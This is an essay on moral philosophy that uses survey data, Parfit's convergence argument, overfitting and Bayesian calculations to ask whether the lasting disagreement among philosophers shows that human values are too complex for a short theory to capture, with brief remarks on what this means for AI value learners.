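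In both trolley cases, the act kills one person to save five. Of the 1,401 philosophers for whom PhilPapers has data on both cases, 690 accepted switching but not pushing, 370 accepted both, 334 accepted neither, and 7 accepted only pushing. A rule of saving the greater number would recommend both acts, but only about a quarter of the philosophers accepted both. Nearly half accepted switching but not pushing, so a theory that fits their judgements has to include something that distinguishes the two cases.

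The answers on the experience machine suggest that few philosophers care only about pleasant experiences, although someone might refuse to enter for another reason, such as having children to look after. When PhilPapers asked 967 philosophers directly what well-being consists in, 13% chose hedonism or a similar view, 19% chose the satisfaction of desires, and 53% chose an "objective list" of several goods. Dancy's position, particularism, has more support than Bentham's. Of 984 philosophers, 34% accepted particularism, the view that morality doesn't depend on general principles, and 55% rejected it in favour of generalism.

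In the results of PhilPapers' earlier survey, from 2009, that Maclean's reprinted, 25.8% of 931 respondents favoured deontology, 23.6% consequentialism and 18.1% virtue ethics, while 32.3% gave some other answer. PhilPapers' *The Survey questions* shows that respondents in 2009 could choose a general answer such as "accept both" or "an intermediate view", whereas in 2020 they could accept several theories by name. The population was different too, and PhilPapers warns against comparing the headline figures. For comparisons over time, it uses only single answers and matches groups of departments or people. On that basis, support for switching the trolley fell from 68.2% in 2009 to 66.2% in 2020 and opposition rose from 7.6% to 11.9%, so philosophers evidently didn't move closer to agreement on this case.

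Most of these respondents don't specialise in ethics, but specialists are divided too. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers. Of the ethicists, 30% favoured virtue ethics, 29% deontology and 10% consequentialism, while 29% had no settled position. Among the other philosophers, 33% had no settled position, so the ethicists were only slightly more likely to have settled on a theory.

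### Agreement about cases

Philosophers agree more about which actions are permissible than about why they are. In the 2020 survey, 82% considered abortion in the first three months permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75% considered capital punishment impermissible. No ethical theory had nearly as much support. Philosophers were more divided on some practical questions, such as eating animals, where 48% thought meat permissible, 26% accepted animal products but not meat, and 18% rejected both.

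A survey like this also makes philosophers look more divided than they are, because there is little point in asking questions to which everyone would give the same answer. PhilPapers did not ask whether slavery is wrong. Hardly any moral philosopher today would defend it, and the same goes for:

- torturing a person or an animal for fun
- hanging someone known to be innocent in order to please a crowd
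- breaking a serious promise to save oneself a minor inconvenience
- leaving a child to drown in a shallow pond to keep one's clothes dry.

Consequentialists, Kantians and virtue ethicists all condemn these acts. Some of this agreement is recent. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. The agreement is hard to attribute to the success of any one theory, because the people who agree hold different theories.

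The list is short, but each item covers very many possible acts. A learner that got every item right would avoid many of the worst mistakes. The list would help it less with questions on which decent people differ, such as whether a council should build a park or a housing estate.

### Do the theories converge?

Derek Parfit thought that moral theories disagree less deeply than they seem to. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he hoped that secular ethics, which he considered still young, might one day reach agreement. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival theories already imply that the same acts are wrong, and he described their supporters as climbing the same mountain on different sides.

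Baumann (2018) reconstructs Parfit's argument in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*. It begins with the Kantian principle that everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. Parfit then claims that each of us has reasons to want whatever outcome is best from an impartial point of view, and that our other reasons, such as self-interest, don't decisively outweigh them. So everyone could rationally will the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. He argues that these are the only principles everyone could rationally will, so the Kantian has to follow the same principles as a rule consequentialist, someone who judges acts by the rules with the best results. If no other principles are acceptable to everyone, nobody could reasonably reject these, so Scanlon's contractualism supports them too. Parfit called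 the combination of the three views the Triple Theory.

The Triple Theory fits into one sentence, so it is a candidate for the short theory that philosophers have been looking for. But that sentence contains the words "rationally", "reasonably" and "best". To apply it, someone would first have to say which outcomes are best, so the council would still face the same three columns.

Many philosophers also reject the steps. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts Parfit with Sidgwick, who tried to persuade intuitionists on their own terms. Parfit relies on views about reasons and rationality that Kantians may not share, so they can consistently reject his conclusion. Baumann notes that members of all three schools complain that Parfit misrepresents them. According to *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, a later chapter by Baumann, the agreement also only partly includes act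 consequentialism, a major view that judges each act by its own results. Act consequentialists are usually the ones furthest from the other schools.

Crisp finds none of the three parts of the Triple Theory especially plausible, because he thinks our reasons to act depend much more directly on people's well-being. He suspects that if the theory gives the right verdicts, it does so only because following its principles would, say, maximise well-being. He allows that egoists, consequentialists and deontologists could in principle agree on every act. An egoist might follow all the usual moral rules to avoid the unpleasantness of guilt and punishment. Crisp thinks such complete agreement is unlikely but worth seeking, and he would like moral philosophers to be less combative.

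In his view, agreement about explanations is impossible, because a consequentialist who accepted the deontologist's explanation would no longer be a consequentialist. Baumann develops this point by granting Parfit everything he claims and supposing that the three theories give the same verdict on every act, past, present and future. On all three, a man who borrows money he can't repay would be acting wrongly. The consequentialist would say this is because accepting such behaviour makes things go worse, and the Kantian would say it is because not everyone could will the man's principle. These explanations are incompatible, and no verdict could decide between them. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, which occurs when two theories fit all possible evidence but give different accounts of what lies behind it.

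An easier way to produce such pairs is to rewrite a rival theory in consequentialist terms. "Keep your promises" becomes "Don't let it be a consequence of your act that you have broken a promise". Nozick thought this gimmicky, and Paul Hurley objects that the ranking of outcomes may then explain nothing, since the original theory supplies all the verdicts. Baumann doesn't think this refutes the rewritten theories, because someone could have arrived at them independently. But he considers Parfit's long argument a better example because no simple recipe produced it.

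If one standard procedure turns any deontological theory into a consequentialist one with the same verdicts, the new theory's program is longer than the original's by at most a fixed number of bits, as with a change of programming language. Knowing whether a theory is called deontological or consequentialist is therefore little help in estimating how long a description its verdicts need.

More generally, if two theories agree on every act, their verdicts have the same description length, whichever explanation is correct. Philosophers could disagree forever about why slavery and false promises are wrong even if a short program could list everything that is wrong. If the theories agreed on every act, a learner that needed only the verdicts could safely use the shortest theory. If they agreed only on the cases philosophers have discussed so far, the learner would be in the same position as the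 assistant that had seen Ana buy rice, soap and batteries and then had to choose her eggs.

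## How moral theories trade simplicity against fit

A moral theory can agree with every judgement that philosophers have considered and still be wrong about the next case. Statisticians run the same risk when they fit a curve to measurements that contain errors. A curve through every point tends to predict new points badly, so they accept some misses to get a simpler curve. If moral judgements contain errors too, a short theory that conflicts with a few of them may still be the best one available, and not every conflict can count as a refutation in the argument from history.

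### Judgements as points on a graph

In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers describes moral theories as models that take in the facts of a case and predict what is right or wrong. Each data point pairs a description of a case with a verdict. For example, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient to save five others, and the verdict is that she may not.

Some moral data can be plotted on a graph. Suppose an ethicist asks people how wrong it is, from 0 to 10, to break a promise that would take 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 hours to keep. The average answers are 9, 7, 7, 4 and 3. The straight line "9 minus 1.5 for every hour" has two parameters, the starting value and the slope, and misses three of the averages by up to one point. A polynomial with five parameters fits all five averages exactly. For a promise that would take five hours, the line predicts 1.5 and the polynomial predicts 19, which is above the scale's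 maximum of 10.

*Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (Williamson, 2023) explains that the same trick works for any number of points. A polynomial with n parameters can go through n points. It usually misses new data, and a polynomial refitted to include them may swing even more wildly. A curve this flexible also hides mistakes. If somebody typed 7 instead of 6 for the two-hour promise, that answer would be noticeably off the straight line, but the polynomial would bend to go through it.

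In 1994, the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued that the danger of overfitting helps to explain and justify scientists' preference for simple theories. They relied on a criterion by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a family of curves will predict new data of the same kind:

score = ln(likelihood of the best-fitting curve) − number of parameters

The likelihood is the probability of the data if that curve is correct. An extra parameter therefore improves the score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. For the promises, suppose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The log-likelihood is then minus half the sum of the squared misses, plus a constant that is the same for every model.

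| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every broken promise is equally wrong | 1 | −12 | −13 |
| Straight line | 2 | −0.75 | −2.75 |
| Polynomial through every point | 5 | 0 | −5 |

The straight line ranks first, and the simplest model ranks last because it ignores an obvious pattern. The criterion gives a reason to avoid models with too many parameters, which will learn the errors in the data, but no reason to think that the truth is simple. That reason applies only if the data contain errors, which is consistent with Sober's view that a preference for simplicity always rests on assumptions about the subject.

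According to *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection*, the criterion is reliable only if there are reasons independent of the current data to consider each model. Ethicists often break this condition by designing a principle to handle an awkward case they have already met. Counting the parameters of the finished principle leaves out the other principles they could have designed if they had judged the case the other way.

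### Exceptions as parameters

Most moral theories contain no numbers, so it's less clear what their parameters are. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, counts any place where a theory's supporters can choose among several assumptions to suit the evidence. Exceptions to a principle count as parameters in this sense. "Keep your promises" has no exceptions, but someone who thinks you should miss lunch with a friend to help a car crash victim may add "unless a life is at stake". After a few more cases, the principle may also need clauses about promises made under threat, promises to the dead and promises to do something wrong. Each clause improves the fit but gives later ethicists another way to explain away a bad prediction.

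Williamson warns that nobody can count such parameters exactly. Even in mathematics the count can be misleading, since a single real number can encode any finite list of real numbers, and a three-parameter wave can fit data that plainly come from a four-parameter cubic curve. Description length avoids the encoding problem, because packing ten numbers into one doesn't reduce the bits needed to write them down to a given precision, but the length of an exception still depends on the language used to state it.

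W. D. Ross, who listed seven basic duties, put fit ahead of simplicity. Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, quotes his remark that loyalty to the facts is "worth more than a symmetrical architectonic or a hastily reached simplicity". Ross thought the basic duties were as self-evident as mathematical axioms, so he had little reason to give one up just because a simpler theory omitted it.

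Powers thinks that ethicists are generally too willing to adjust their theories. Her historical example is Kant's principle that we must never treat persons merely as means, which makes no distinction between men and women. Many of Kant's contemporaries thought it proper for husbands to rule their wives, and Kant himself wrote of the husband's superiority. A theorist could make the principle fit that judgement by adding a clause about the superiority of husbands. Powers doesn't claim that Kant reasoned this way, but she uses the amended theory to show what overfitting costs:

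- The new clause has no support apart from the judgement it was brought in to fit.
- A theorist willing to add such clauses could fit any set of judgements, so fitting these ones is no achievement.
- The amended theory makes new errors, since it also approves of unequal incomes and of keeping women out of public life.
- The theorist loses the chance to notice that the original judgement was wrong.

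Powers sees the same habit in the literature on trolley cases. The index of a 2022 book by Frances Kamm lists 25 of them under "trolley problem", many with variations. In Kamm's Tractor Case, a trolley and a deadly tractor are both heading for five people. If someone turns the trolley, it will hit one person, whose body will stop the tractor. Ethicists revise their principles to fit verdicts on cases like this, but Powers knows of no accepted practice for checking whether they have overfitted.

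Scientists often test a model on data they held back while building it. Powers doubts that ethicists have enough good data to spare, or a sensible way to choose which cases to hold back. She accepts simplicity only as a tiebreaker between otherwise equal theories. Her main remedy is to choose cases more carefully, favouring those that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. "Harming one person to save many" generates both the trolley and footbridge cases, but the Tractor Case needs an extra clause. If a principle gives an odd result in the Tractor Case, it may be better to keep the principle unchanged.

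This may exclude too much, since real decisions are often as complicated as the Tractor Case, and Powers accepts that some complicated cases could be very important. Her remedy also doesn't protect the simplest theories from counterexamples, because the footbridge case passes her test, and that is the case in which most philosophers reject the rule of saving the greater number.

Williamson also sees overfitting in the theory of knowledge, where philosophers kept finding counterexamples to new definitions and adding conditions to handle them. He compares these conditions to the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers added to planetary orbits. A community that drops a theory after one accepted counterexample will sooner or later drop a true theory because of a mistaken judgement. He wants philosophers to weigh simplicity somewhat more and trust their data somewhat less, without going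 to the opposite extreme.

Even then, the simple theory doesn't automatically win. *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting* uses overfitting to argue that the famous counterexamples to the oldest definition of knowledge, justified true belief, shouldn't be treated as decisive. Williamson agrees that the idea deserves a hearing but thinks the definition is bad for other reasons. He says that to save it, someone would have to identify the mental shortcut that misleads us about the counterexamples, show independently that people use it, show how it produces the mistaken verdict, and explain why "knowledge" still means justified true belief. A utilitarian who dismisses the footbridge verdict as an error has a similar burden.

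### Whether the scientific reasons carry over

Huemer examines four reasons why scientists might be right to prefer simple theories:

1. The preference has a good record.
2. Theories can be more and more complex without limit, so the most complex ones must have very low probabilities.
3. There are more complex theories than simple ones, so each complex theory gets a smaller share of the probability.
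4. Simple theories make sharper predictions, and so gain more support when those predictions come true.

He considers the fourth the most promising and illustrates it with a lamp and a computer that go off at the same moment. One power cut explains this better than a burnt-out bulb and a separate crash, because a power cut would turn both off together, while the two faults could have happened hours apart. But suppose the owner comes home after six months and finds both off. Two faults are now the better explanation, although one power cut is still the simpler one, because power cuts are short and one would have had to start just before she arrived, whereas the two faults could have happened at any time in the six months.

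In the second case, Huemer sees no reason to give the power-cut explanation extra credit for being simple. One could likewise deny that simplicity is a virtue in itself for moral theories. We would then credit a theory for unifying our judgements and predicting new ones. Theories that do this well are often short, but we would give them no extra credit for that.

Huemer tests the four reasons on two philosophical disputes, over whether the mind is physical and over whether properties exist in addition to the things that have them. None of them carries over naturally. For example, philosophy has no record of successful prediction comparable to that of science, and both sides of the dispute about the mind can accommodate whatever links scientists find between brain and experience. He concludes that in typical philosophical contexts, positing fewer kinds of thing does not make a theory more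 likely to be true.

He doesn't use the dispute between one moral principle and several as an example, but his reasons fit it better. There is no upper limit on the number of basic duties a theory can have, as his second reason requires, and there are more possible lists of ten duties than single principles, as his third requires. Zhao relies on the fourth reason.

### Zhao's argument in numbers

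Zhao starts from a set of moral facts, such as that it is wrong to injure people, break promises, or fail to return kindness. Pluralists explain each fact by a separate duty, while monists explain them all by one feature, such as causing suffering. If there are n possible duties and each could hold or fail independently, pluralism allows 2^n patterns of right and wrong. If there are m features that could be the basis of morality, and each one settles every case, monism allows only m patterns. Monism therefore makes a sharper prediction, and the facts support it more strongly if they match.

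Zhao states this without numbers. Take ten kinds of act and 20 candidate features, so that pluralism allows 2^10 = 1,024 patterns and monism 20. Suppose that each theory starts with a probability of one half and spreads it equally over its own patterns. If our judgements were infallible and one of the 20 features matched them all, the odds for monism would be

(1/20) / (1/1,024) = 51.2 to 1.

Monism and pluralism start with equal priors, so this advantage doesn't come from a simplicity prior on monism as a whole. But each particular monist theory has a prior of 1/40 and each particular pluralist one 1/2,048, a difference of about 5.7 bits. Huemer makes the general point that a simple theory's advantage can appear as a higher likelihood when we compare broad theories, or as a higher prior when we compare specific versions of them.

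Now let each judgement be wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and let the best principle conflict with k of the ten judgements. Pluralism gives every pattern of judgements a probability of 1/1,024 whatever e is, because errors only turn one equally likely pattern into another. Monism gives our judgements a probability of about (1/20) × e^k × (1 − e)^(10 − k), so the odds for monism are

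51.2 × e^k × (1 − e)^(10 − k).

With an error rate of 10%, one conflict makes the odds for monism 51.2 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 = 1.98, or about 2 to 1. Two conflicts make them 51.2 × 0.1^2 × 0.9^8 = 0.22, or about 4.5 to 1 in favor of pluralism. At this error rate, each extra conflict divides the odds for monism by nine.

| Error rate | No conflicts | One conflict | Two conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | monism, 46 to 1 | pluralism, 2.1 to 1 | pluralism, 212 to 1 |
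| 5% | monism, 31 to 1 | monism, 1.6 to 1 | pluralism, 12 to 1 |
| 10% | monism, 18 to 1 | monism, 2.0 to 1 | pluralism, 4.5 to 1 |
| 20% | monism, 5.5 to 1 | monism, 1.4 to 1 | pluralism, 2.9 to 1 |

The table counts only the best of the 20 principles. If each of the others conflicts with half the judgements, including them changes the odds by less than 3% at error rates up to 10%. At a 20% error rate, including them cuts pluralism's lead when there are two conflicts from 2.9 to about 2.2.

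With more data, a single principle can remain favored despite more conflicts. If there are 20 kinds of act instead of ten, with the same 20 features and 10% error rate, monism is favored by almost 9 to 1 when there are three conflicts, and the theories are about even when there are four.

The result also depends on how many features the monist could have used. With a thousand candidate features, monism would allow almost as many patterns as pluralism, and its advantage would disappear. A philosopher who invents a complicated feature after seeing the judgements can't fairly claim to have chosen from a list of 20.

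Pluralists can object that the argument gives each of their duties only an even chance in advance. Ross would hardly have thought, before consulting his judgements, that promise-breaking was as likely to be fine as wrong. Suppose a pluralist instead gives each of the ten facts an 80% chance in advance. With a 10% error rate, each judgement then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and all ten together have a probability of 0.74^10, or about 0.049. A single principle that matches every judgement gives them a probability of only about 0.017, so pluralism now leads by 2.8 to 1. The monist can reply by giving suffering a better chance in advance than the other 19 features. Both moves are legitimate if there are reasons for them, so the conclusion depends heavily on what each side may assume before looking at the data.

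In Zhao's account, the choice between a short revisionary theory and a longer one that fits better depends on how much more specific the short theory's predictions are, how plausible each theory was beforehand, and how far we trust our judgements. He thinks this explains why philosophers differ. Naturalists, who regard moral facts as part of the natural world, often expect them to be simple because nature often is. Non-naturalists have less reason to expect simplicity, and many of them reject general principles altogether.

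### How much error, and of what kind

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Why health is not special* (2002) that the more error we expect in our intuitions, the more we should prefer simple principles that depend less on context. He adds that this might, but need not, lead us all the way to something like utilitarianism.

A single exception shows how this works. Suppose a principle conflicts with one of ten judgements. Either the principle has no exceptions and the judgement is a mistake, or the principle has an exception for one of the ten acts. Give these two accounts equal prior probabilities, and let any of the ten acts be equally likely to be the exception. The probabilities of the judgements are then

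- no exceptions: e × (1 − e)^9
- one exception: (1/10) × [(1 − e)^10 + 9 × e^2 × (1 − e)^8].

The last term covers the case in which the exception is one of the other nine acts and two judgements are mistaken. With an error rate of 5%, the account with an exception is 1.9 times as probable as the one without. At 10% the two are equally probable, and at 20% the account without an exception is 1.6 times as probable. So Hanson is right that expecting more error should make us slower to add exceptions.

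But his rule doesn't mean that doubting our judgements makes a simple theory more credible overall. In the earlier table, when there are no conflicts, monism's lead over pluralism shrinks from 46:1 to 5.5:1 as the error rate rises. With one conflict, its lead is greatest at an error rate of 10%. If half our judgements were wrong, they would provide no evidence for any theory.

These calculations also treat errors as independent, like misprints. But McIntyre (2026) argues in *Parsimony and Overfitting* that when philosophers' intuitions are unreliable, the cause is usually a bias that pushes them in one direction, and preferring simpler theories doesn't correct a bias. He concludes that the success of simple models in science can't justify philosophers' use of simplicity.

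Bias can help or harm a simple theory. Suppose the best principle conflicts with two judgements, both of which favour our own relatives. If one bias produced both, and had a 10% chance of doing so, the two conflicts count as one error. The odds then change from 4.5 to 1 for pluralism to 51.2 × 0.1 × 0.9^8 = 2.2 to 1 for monism. But a bias can itself be simple. If favouritism towards our own group shaped all ten judgements, "our group matters more" might be among the 20 candidate principles and match every judgement. The odds would then be 18 to 1 for that principle over pluralism, even though it could be false.

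A better defence against bias is to ask where a judgement came from. In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) proposes distrusting intuitions that favour ourselves, endorse our own culture's practices or would have helped our ancestors reproduce, especially if they fit badly with our other intuitions. He thinks careful philosophers who do this will probably end up far from common sense. He describes the usual form of reflective equilibrium as making only the smallest change that renders our beliefs coherent, which tends to leave common sense mostly intact.

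Huemer is more optimistic than critics who think unreliable intuitions can't correct each other. He imagines a detective who interviews six witnesses separately about a getaway car. Two give the same number plate, and the other four give four different ones. The two who agree are probably right, even though most of the witnesses are wrong, because two people are unlikely to hit on the same wrong number by chance. This reasoning fails if the two share a source of error, such as a mistaken news report they both read. Judgements can share a bias in the same way, so Huemer needs his filters as well as agreement among the judgements that remain.

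### Theories of what is right and theories of what people value

Zhao's argument assumes that there are moral facts for a theory to match. It favors simple theories because they are more likely to be true, so someone who thinks that no moral claims are true can't use it. Zhao considers three other reasons to prefer simple theories and finds them weak.

Simple moral theories may be no more convenient than complex ones. People usually make everyday moral judgements quickly and without effort, while a utilitarian may have to work out the consequences of many possible acts. Even if a simple theory were easier to use, it would be unclear how much fit we should give up for the convenience.

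Shelly Kagan offers what looks like a moral reason for preferring simpler theories. A principle based on skin colour might match a slaveholder's intuitions perfectly, but that wouldn't justify it. Kagan therefore rejects distinctions that no wider distinction explains, which leads towards shorter theories. Zhao replies that most people accept some distinctions of this kind even after reflection, such as the one between a friend and a stranger. Every chain of explanations also has to end in a distinction that nothing further explains, which in Kagan's own theory is the one between doing the most good and doing less.

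Finally, some people prefer unified principles. Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who rejected moral realism, said that he pursued general principles out of a wish to be "whole and interconnected". Zhao thinks this preference can't justify demands on people who don't share it, such as condemning them for refusing to kill one person to save five. The same objection applies to a programmer who gives a value learner a steep simplicity prior because she likes tidy theories, since the learner will make choices for other people.

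Neither Zhao's conclusion nor Carlsmith's doubt about simplifying our values is a problem for a learner that is meant to learn facts about people. Zhao also uses "realism" broadly enough to include moral truths that depend on people's minds. His reasoning about likelihoods can therefore apply to theories of people's values, but with different priors and error rates.

We have to base the prior on what we know about people. Zhao himself cites psychological work attributing everyday moral judgements to a fast, complex system that responds to many features in ways that are hard to formalise. If that is right, we should expect a model of these judgements to be long, whatever the true principles of ethics are.

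What counts as an error also changes. Aristotle's approval of slavery was a moral mistake, but it may be excellent evidence of what he valued. If a learner's target is what people value now, errors are slips, misunderstandings and answers that depend on the question's wording. These may be much less common than moral mistakes, and when errors are rare enough, a judgement that conflicts with a principle is more likely to be a real exception than a mistake. If the target is instead what people would value after reflection, more of their present judgements may count as errors, and the case for leaving out exceptions is stronger.

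Williamson considers an AI system trained on a vast set of human verdicts about imaginary cases, with no limit on its parameters. He allows that it might answer questions about new cases much as people do, which would be a success for a learner that only has to predict people's verdicts. But he thinks it would help philosophers little, because it would offer no intelligible theory and wouldn't show which human verdicts were false.

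## Whether disagreement among philosophers is evidence of complexity

The argument from history assumes that if a short theory fitted people's moral judgements, philosophers would probably have found it by now and agreed on it. How strongly their disagreement supports complexity depends mostly on how likely they would have been to do so.

Call values simple if some short theory fits people's judgements, and complex if none does. Start from even odds, and suppose that lasting disagreement among philosophers has a probability of 0.9 if values are complex and 0.6 if they are simple. By Bayes' rule, the probability of complexity, given the disagreement, is

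0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

If philosophers would almost certainly have agreed on a short theory, the second probability might be 0.1, and the result is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. These numbers are illustrations, since nobody has measured either probability.

The 0.9 may also be too high. If no short theory fits, philosophers might have noticed and agreed that there are many basic values, much as botanists agree that no short formula generates the list of the world's plants. The table shows the effect of lowering the 0.9 to 0.6 for this reason.

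| Probability of lasting disagreement if values are simple | Probability of complexity, using 0.9 | Probability of complexity, using 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 86% |

Even the strongest result, odds of 9 to 1, offsets only about three bits of extra length under a prior that halves an account's weight for each bit.

The probability that philosophers would disagree even if a short theory fit human values depends on whether they have methods that can settle such questions. Without such methods, they would disagree whatever values are like. With them, suppose there is a 5% chance that they would still disagree. The overall probability is then 0.1 only if we are about 95% sure that they have such methods, and it rises to 0.6 if we are 42% sure. The length of the dispute adds little evidence here, because people without the right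 methods would keep disagreeing however long they argued.

### The youth of secular ethics

Parfit thought it was too early to expect agreement in ethics. In the last paragraph of *Reasons and Persons*, quoted in *Non-Religious Ethics?* (Rosen, 2013), he argues that belief in God held back moral reasoning. Because open disbelief by a majority is recent, he thinks it is "not irrational to have high hopes" that ethics will reach agreement as mathematics has. *How both human history, and the history of ethics, may be just beginning* (Parfit, 1984) dates the systematic study of non-religious ethics to about 1960, and *On What Matters* (London Review of Books) quotes him calling non-religious ethics "the youngest and the least advanced" of the sciences. If he is right, philosophers have been studying it systematically for less than seventy years, and they might easily still disagree even if a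 short theory fits.

The philosopher Brian Leiter finds this implausible. In *Is "Secular Moral Theory" Really Relatively Young?*, he points out that an introductory ethics course may well begin with Aristotle, while a physics course would never begin with Aristotle's physics. Even if we skip the Middle Ages, secular ethics has a history of about 250 years, and biologists have made far more progress in about 150 years of secular biology.

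Some readers who replied to Leiter thought that years were the wrong measure. One suggested counting working hours, since far more people have been paid to do physics than secular ethics. Another noted that genome sequencing is also young and has made progress with little trouble. Avi Craimer defended Parfit by arguing that the method is new. Since the 1970s, he wrote, moral theorists have relied more on judgements about cases and have been willing to accept many principles that interact in complicated ways. But philosophers who work like this are not really looking for a short theory, so their failure to agree on one is poor evidence that none exists.

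If religion were the main obstacle, nonreligious philosophers should agree. Rosen observes that questions of life and death, justice and equality divide secular people too. The 2009 PhilPapers survey, reported in Chalmers (2014), *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, supports him. In the survey, 73% of respondents favored atheism, while 26% favored deontology, the most popular ethical theory. Even if every deontologist was an atheist, only about 36% of the atheists were deontologists, and the other two theories in the survey were less popular.

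Rosen also doubts that religion ever blocked moral reasoning in the way Parfit describes. In mainstream Western Christianity, God's commands match what people can recognise as good by their own reason, which is why Catholic moralists felt free to borrow so much from Aristotle. The youth of non-religious ethics could still explain some of the disagreement among philosophers, but not all of it.

### Disagreement throughout philosophy

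Philosophers also disagree about free will, knowledge and the mind, so their disagreement about ethics may have little to do with values. Chalmers argues that they have converged much less on the big questions of their field than mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 unsolved problems David Hilbert listed in 1900, and partly solved another seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*.

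These other disputes give a rough idea of how often philosophers fail to agree. Chalmers names eight survey questions that have long been big ones. Apart from the one about ethical theories, only two, on God and the external world, have a view with more than 60% support. If the other five of the seven, or 71%, have short answers, we might use 0.71 as the probability of lasting disagreement about a simple matter. The probability that values are complex is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.71), or 56%. We don't know that all the answers are short, but some candidates, such as that nobody has free will, plainly are.

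This estimate is probably biased, because questions tend to leave philosophy once people find a way to settle them. Physics, psychology, logic, linguistics and economics all split off this way. If each had taken one settled question, the share without agreement would fall to five in twelve, and the probability of complexity would rise to 68%. That assumption may be too generous, since Chalmers notes that psychologists have not settled how the mind relates to the body. He also thinks the splitting off of new fields doesn't explain the main puzzle, why some questions proved so much harder to settle than others.

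He considers six further explanations:

- There may be no objective truth for opinions to converge on. Chalmers has some sympathy with this view of ethics but not of philosophy as a whole.
- The parties may be using words differently. He thinks this is common in debates about free will but implausible for many questions about what people ought to do.
- Philosophical claims may be further from clear data. But so are claims about the distant past, many of which scientists have managed to settle.
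- The profession may reward disagreement. He finds it hard to believe that this alone accounts for the difference between the human genome project and the mind–body problem.
- Human minds may have some flaw that keeps them from recognising philosophical truths.
- Natural selection may have had no reason to make people good at philosophy, though it had no obvious reason to make them good at abstract mathematics either.

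Chalmers thinks all six explanations may be partly right, and none of them is that the answers are long. In a footnote, he suspects that complexity and messiness matter in the social sciences, where researchers also agree less than physicists do, but matter less in philosophy. All six explanations could hold even if the correct ethical theory were very short, so each makes it more likely that philosophers would keep disagreeing if values were simple.

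### No agreed way to check an answer

Mathematicians start from axioms and physicists from observations that nearly all their colleagues accept. In philosophy, as Chalmers describes it, an argument for a strong conclusion almost always has a premise that an opponent can deny without giving up much. If a critic argues that hedonism is false because a life in the experience machine would be a bad one, the hedonist can reply that it would be a good one. Philosophers therefore refine their theories more often than they abandon them. Some utilitarians, for example, have adopted a two-level version of their theory, in which people should follow ordinary moral rules in daily life because doing so has the best results.

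Justin Clarke-Doane makes a similar point in his reply to Leiter. Scientists mostly share their data, and someone who misreads an instrument can learn that she has bad eyesight. In ethics, he thinks, the main disagreements are about the data themselves, that is, about what seems evident to each person. When two people disagree about whether abortion is permissible, one of them rarely settles the matter by admitting to bad "moral eyesight".

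If this is right, we should expect people to agree about cases that are easy to judge and disagree where they need an argument to choose between theories. We find roughly this pattern, and we should expect it whether the correct theory is one line long or a thousand pages.

Sharing a method wouldn't necessarily lead philosophers to agree. Helton (2024), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, cites work by Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath on reflective equilibrium. People who use this method well may still reach different conclusions, because they start from different judgements and remove inconsistencies in different ways. People who update by Bayes' rule from different priors can also end up disagreeing.

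Helton imagines two communities of philosophers, each with thousands of members and lasting for centuries. In one, nearly everybody agrees on the big questions, perhaps that morality is wholly a matter of producing pleasure, and argues only about details. In the other, nobody ever settles anything. She can't shake the sense that something is wrong with the first community, even after stipulating that nobody is forcing its members to agree. She argues that either this sense is correct and an ideal philosophical community would not converge, or philosophers' present methods are so unsuited to their task that no amount of skill in using them would bring success. She finds the second option very unappealing and tentatively accepts the first.

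Both options make disagreement likely even if values are simple, but the thought experiment is weak support for either. Chemists have agreed for generations that matter consists of atoms, and few people think this agreement has made chemistry worse. Helton herself suggests that we find it hard to imagine a healthy community of philosophers in agreement partly because we have never seen better methods produce agreement. But her second option would damage the argument from history even in a milder form, in which philosophers' methods are not hopeless but have so far been too weak to identify the right short theory.

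### People who want different things

In the National Humanities Center's *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (2010), Leiter argues that the best explanation of philosophers' disagreement is that there are no objective moral facts, a conclusion he finds in Friedrich Nietzsche. In his view, philosophers can build plausible arguments for incompatible theories because there are always people whose psychological needs make the premises attractive. He says lifelong Kantians never become utilitarians. One of the commentators offered Jan Narveson, who started as a utilitarian and became a libertarian, as a counterexample, but Leiter is surely right that conversions are rare.

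In a passage that Rosen quotes, Parfit writes that it would not matter greatly if morality had several principles that no higher principle unites. But he would be worried by disagreement that nobody could resolve, because it would be a reason to doubt that any moral principles are true.

If philosophers disagree because they want different things, each of them may still want something simple. Suppose 1,000 philosophers each live by one of three principles, each about as long as Kant's, or 500 bits. Listing the principles takes 1,500 bits, and recording who follows which takes another 1,000 × log₂ 3, or about 1,585 bits. The whole group's values therefore take up less than 400 bytes, not counting the definitions of the words. Even if the philosophers never agreed, a learner that served any one of them would need only one sentence and the definitions of its words.

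But if differences in values were the main cause, philosophers should disagree about ordinary cases as much as about theories. Ralph Wedgwood, another of Leiter's commentators, points out that they agree about nearly all ordinary cases. He also doubts that their disagreement about theories goes very deep. A philosopher may defend a theory she thinks is 40% likely to be true because its two rivals are each 30% likely. A colleague who gives the 40% to one of the rivals will argue against her for decades, although their beliefs hardly differ.

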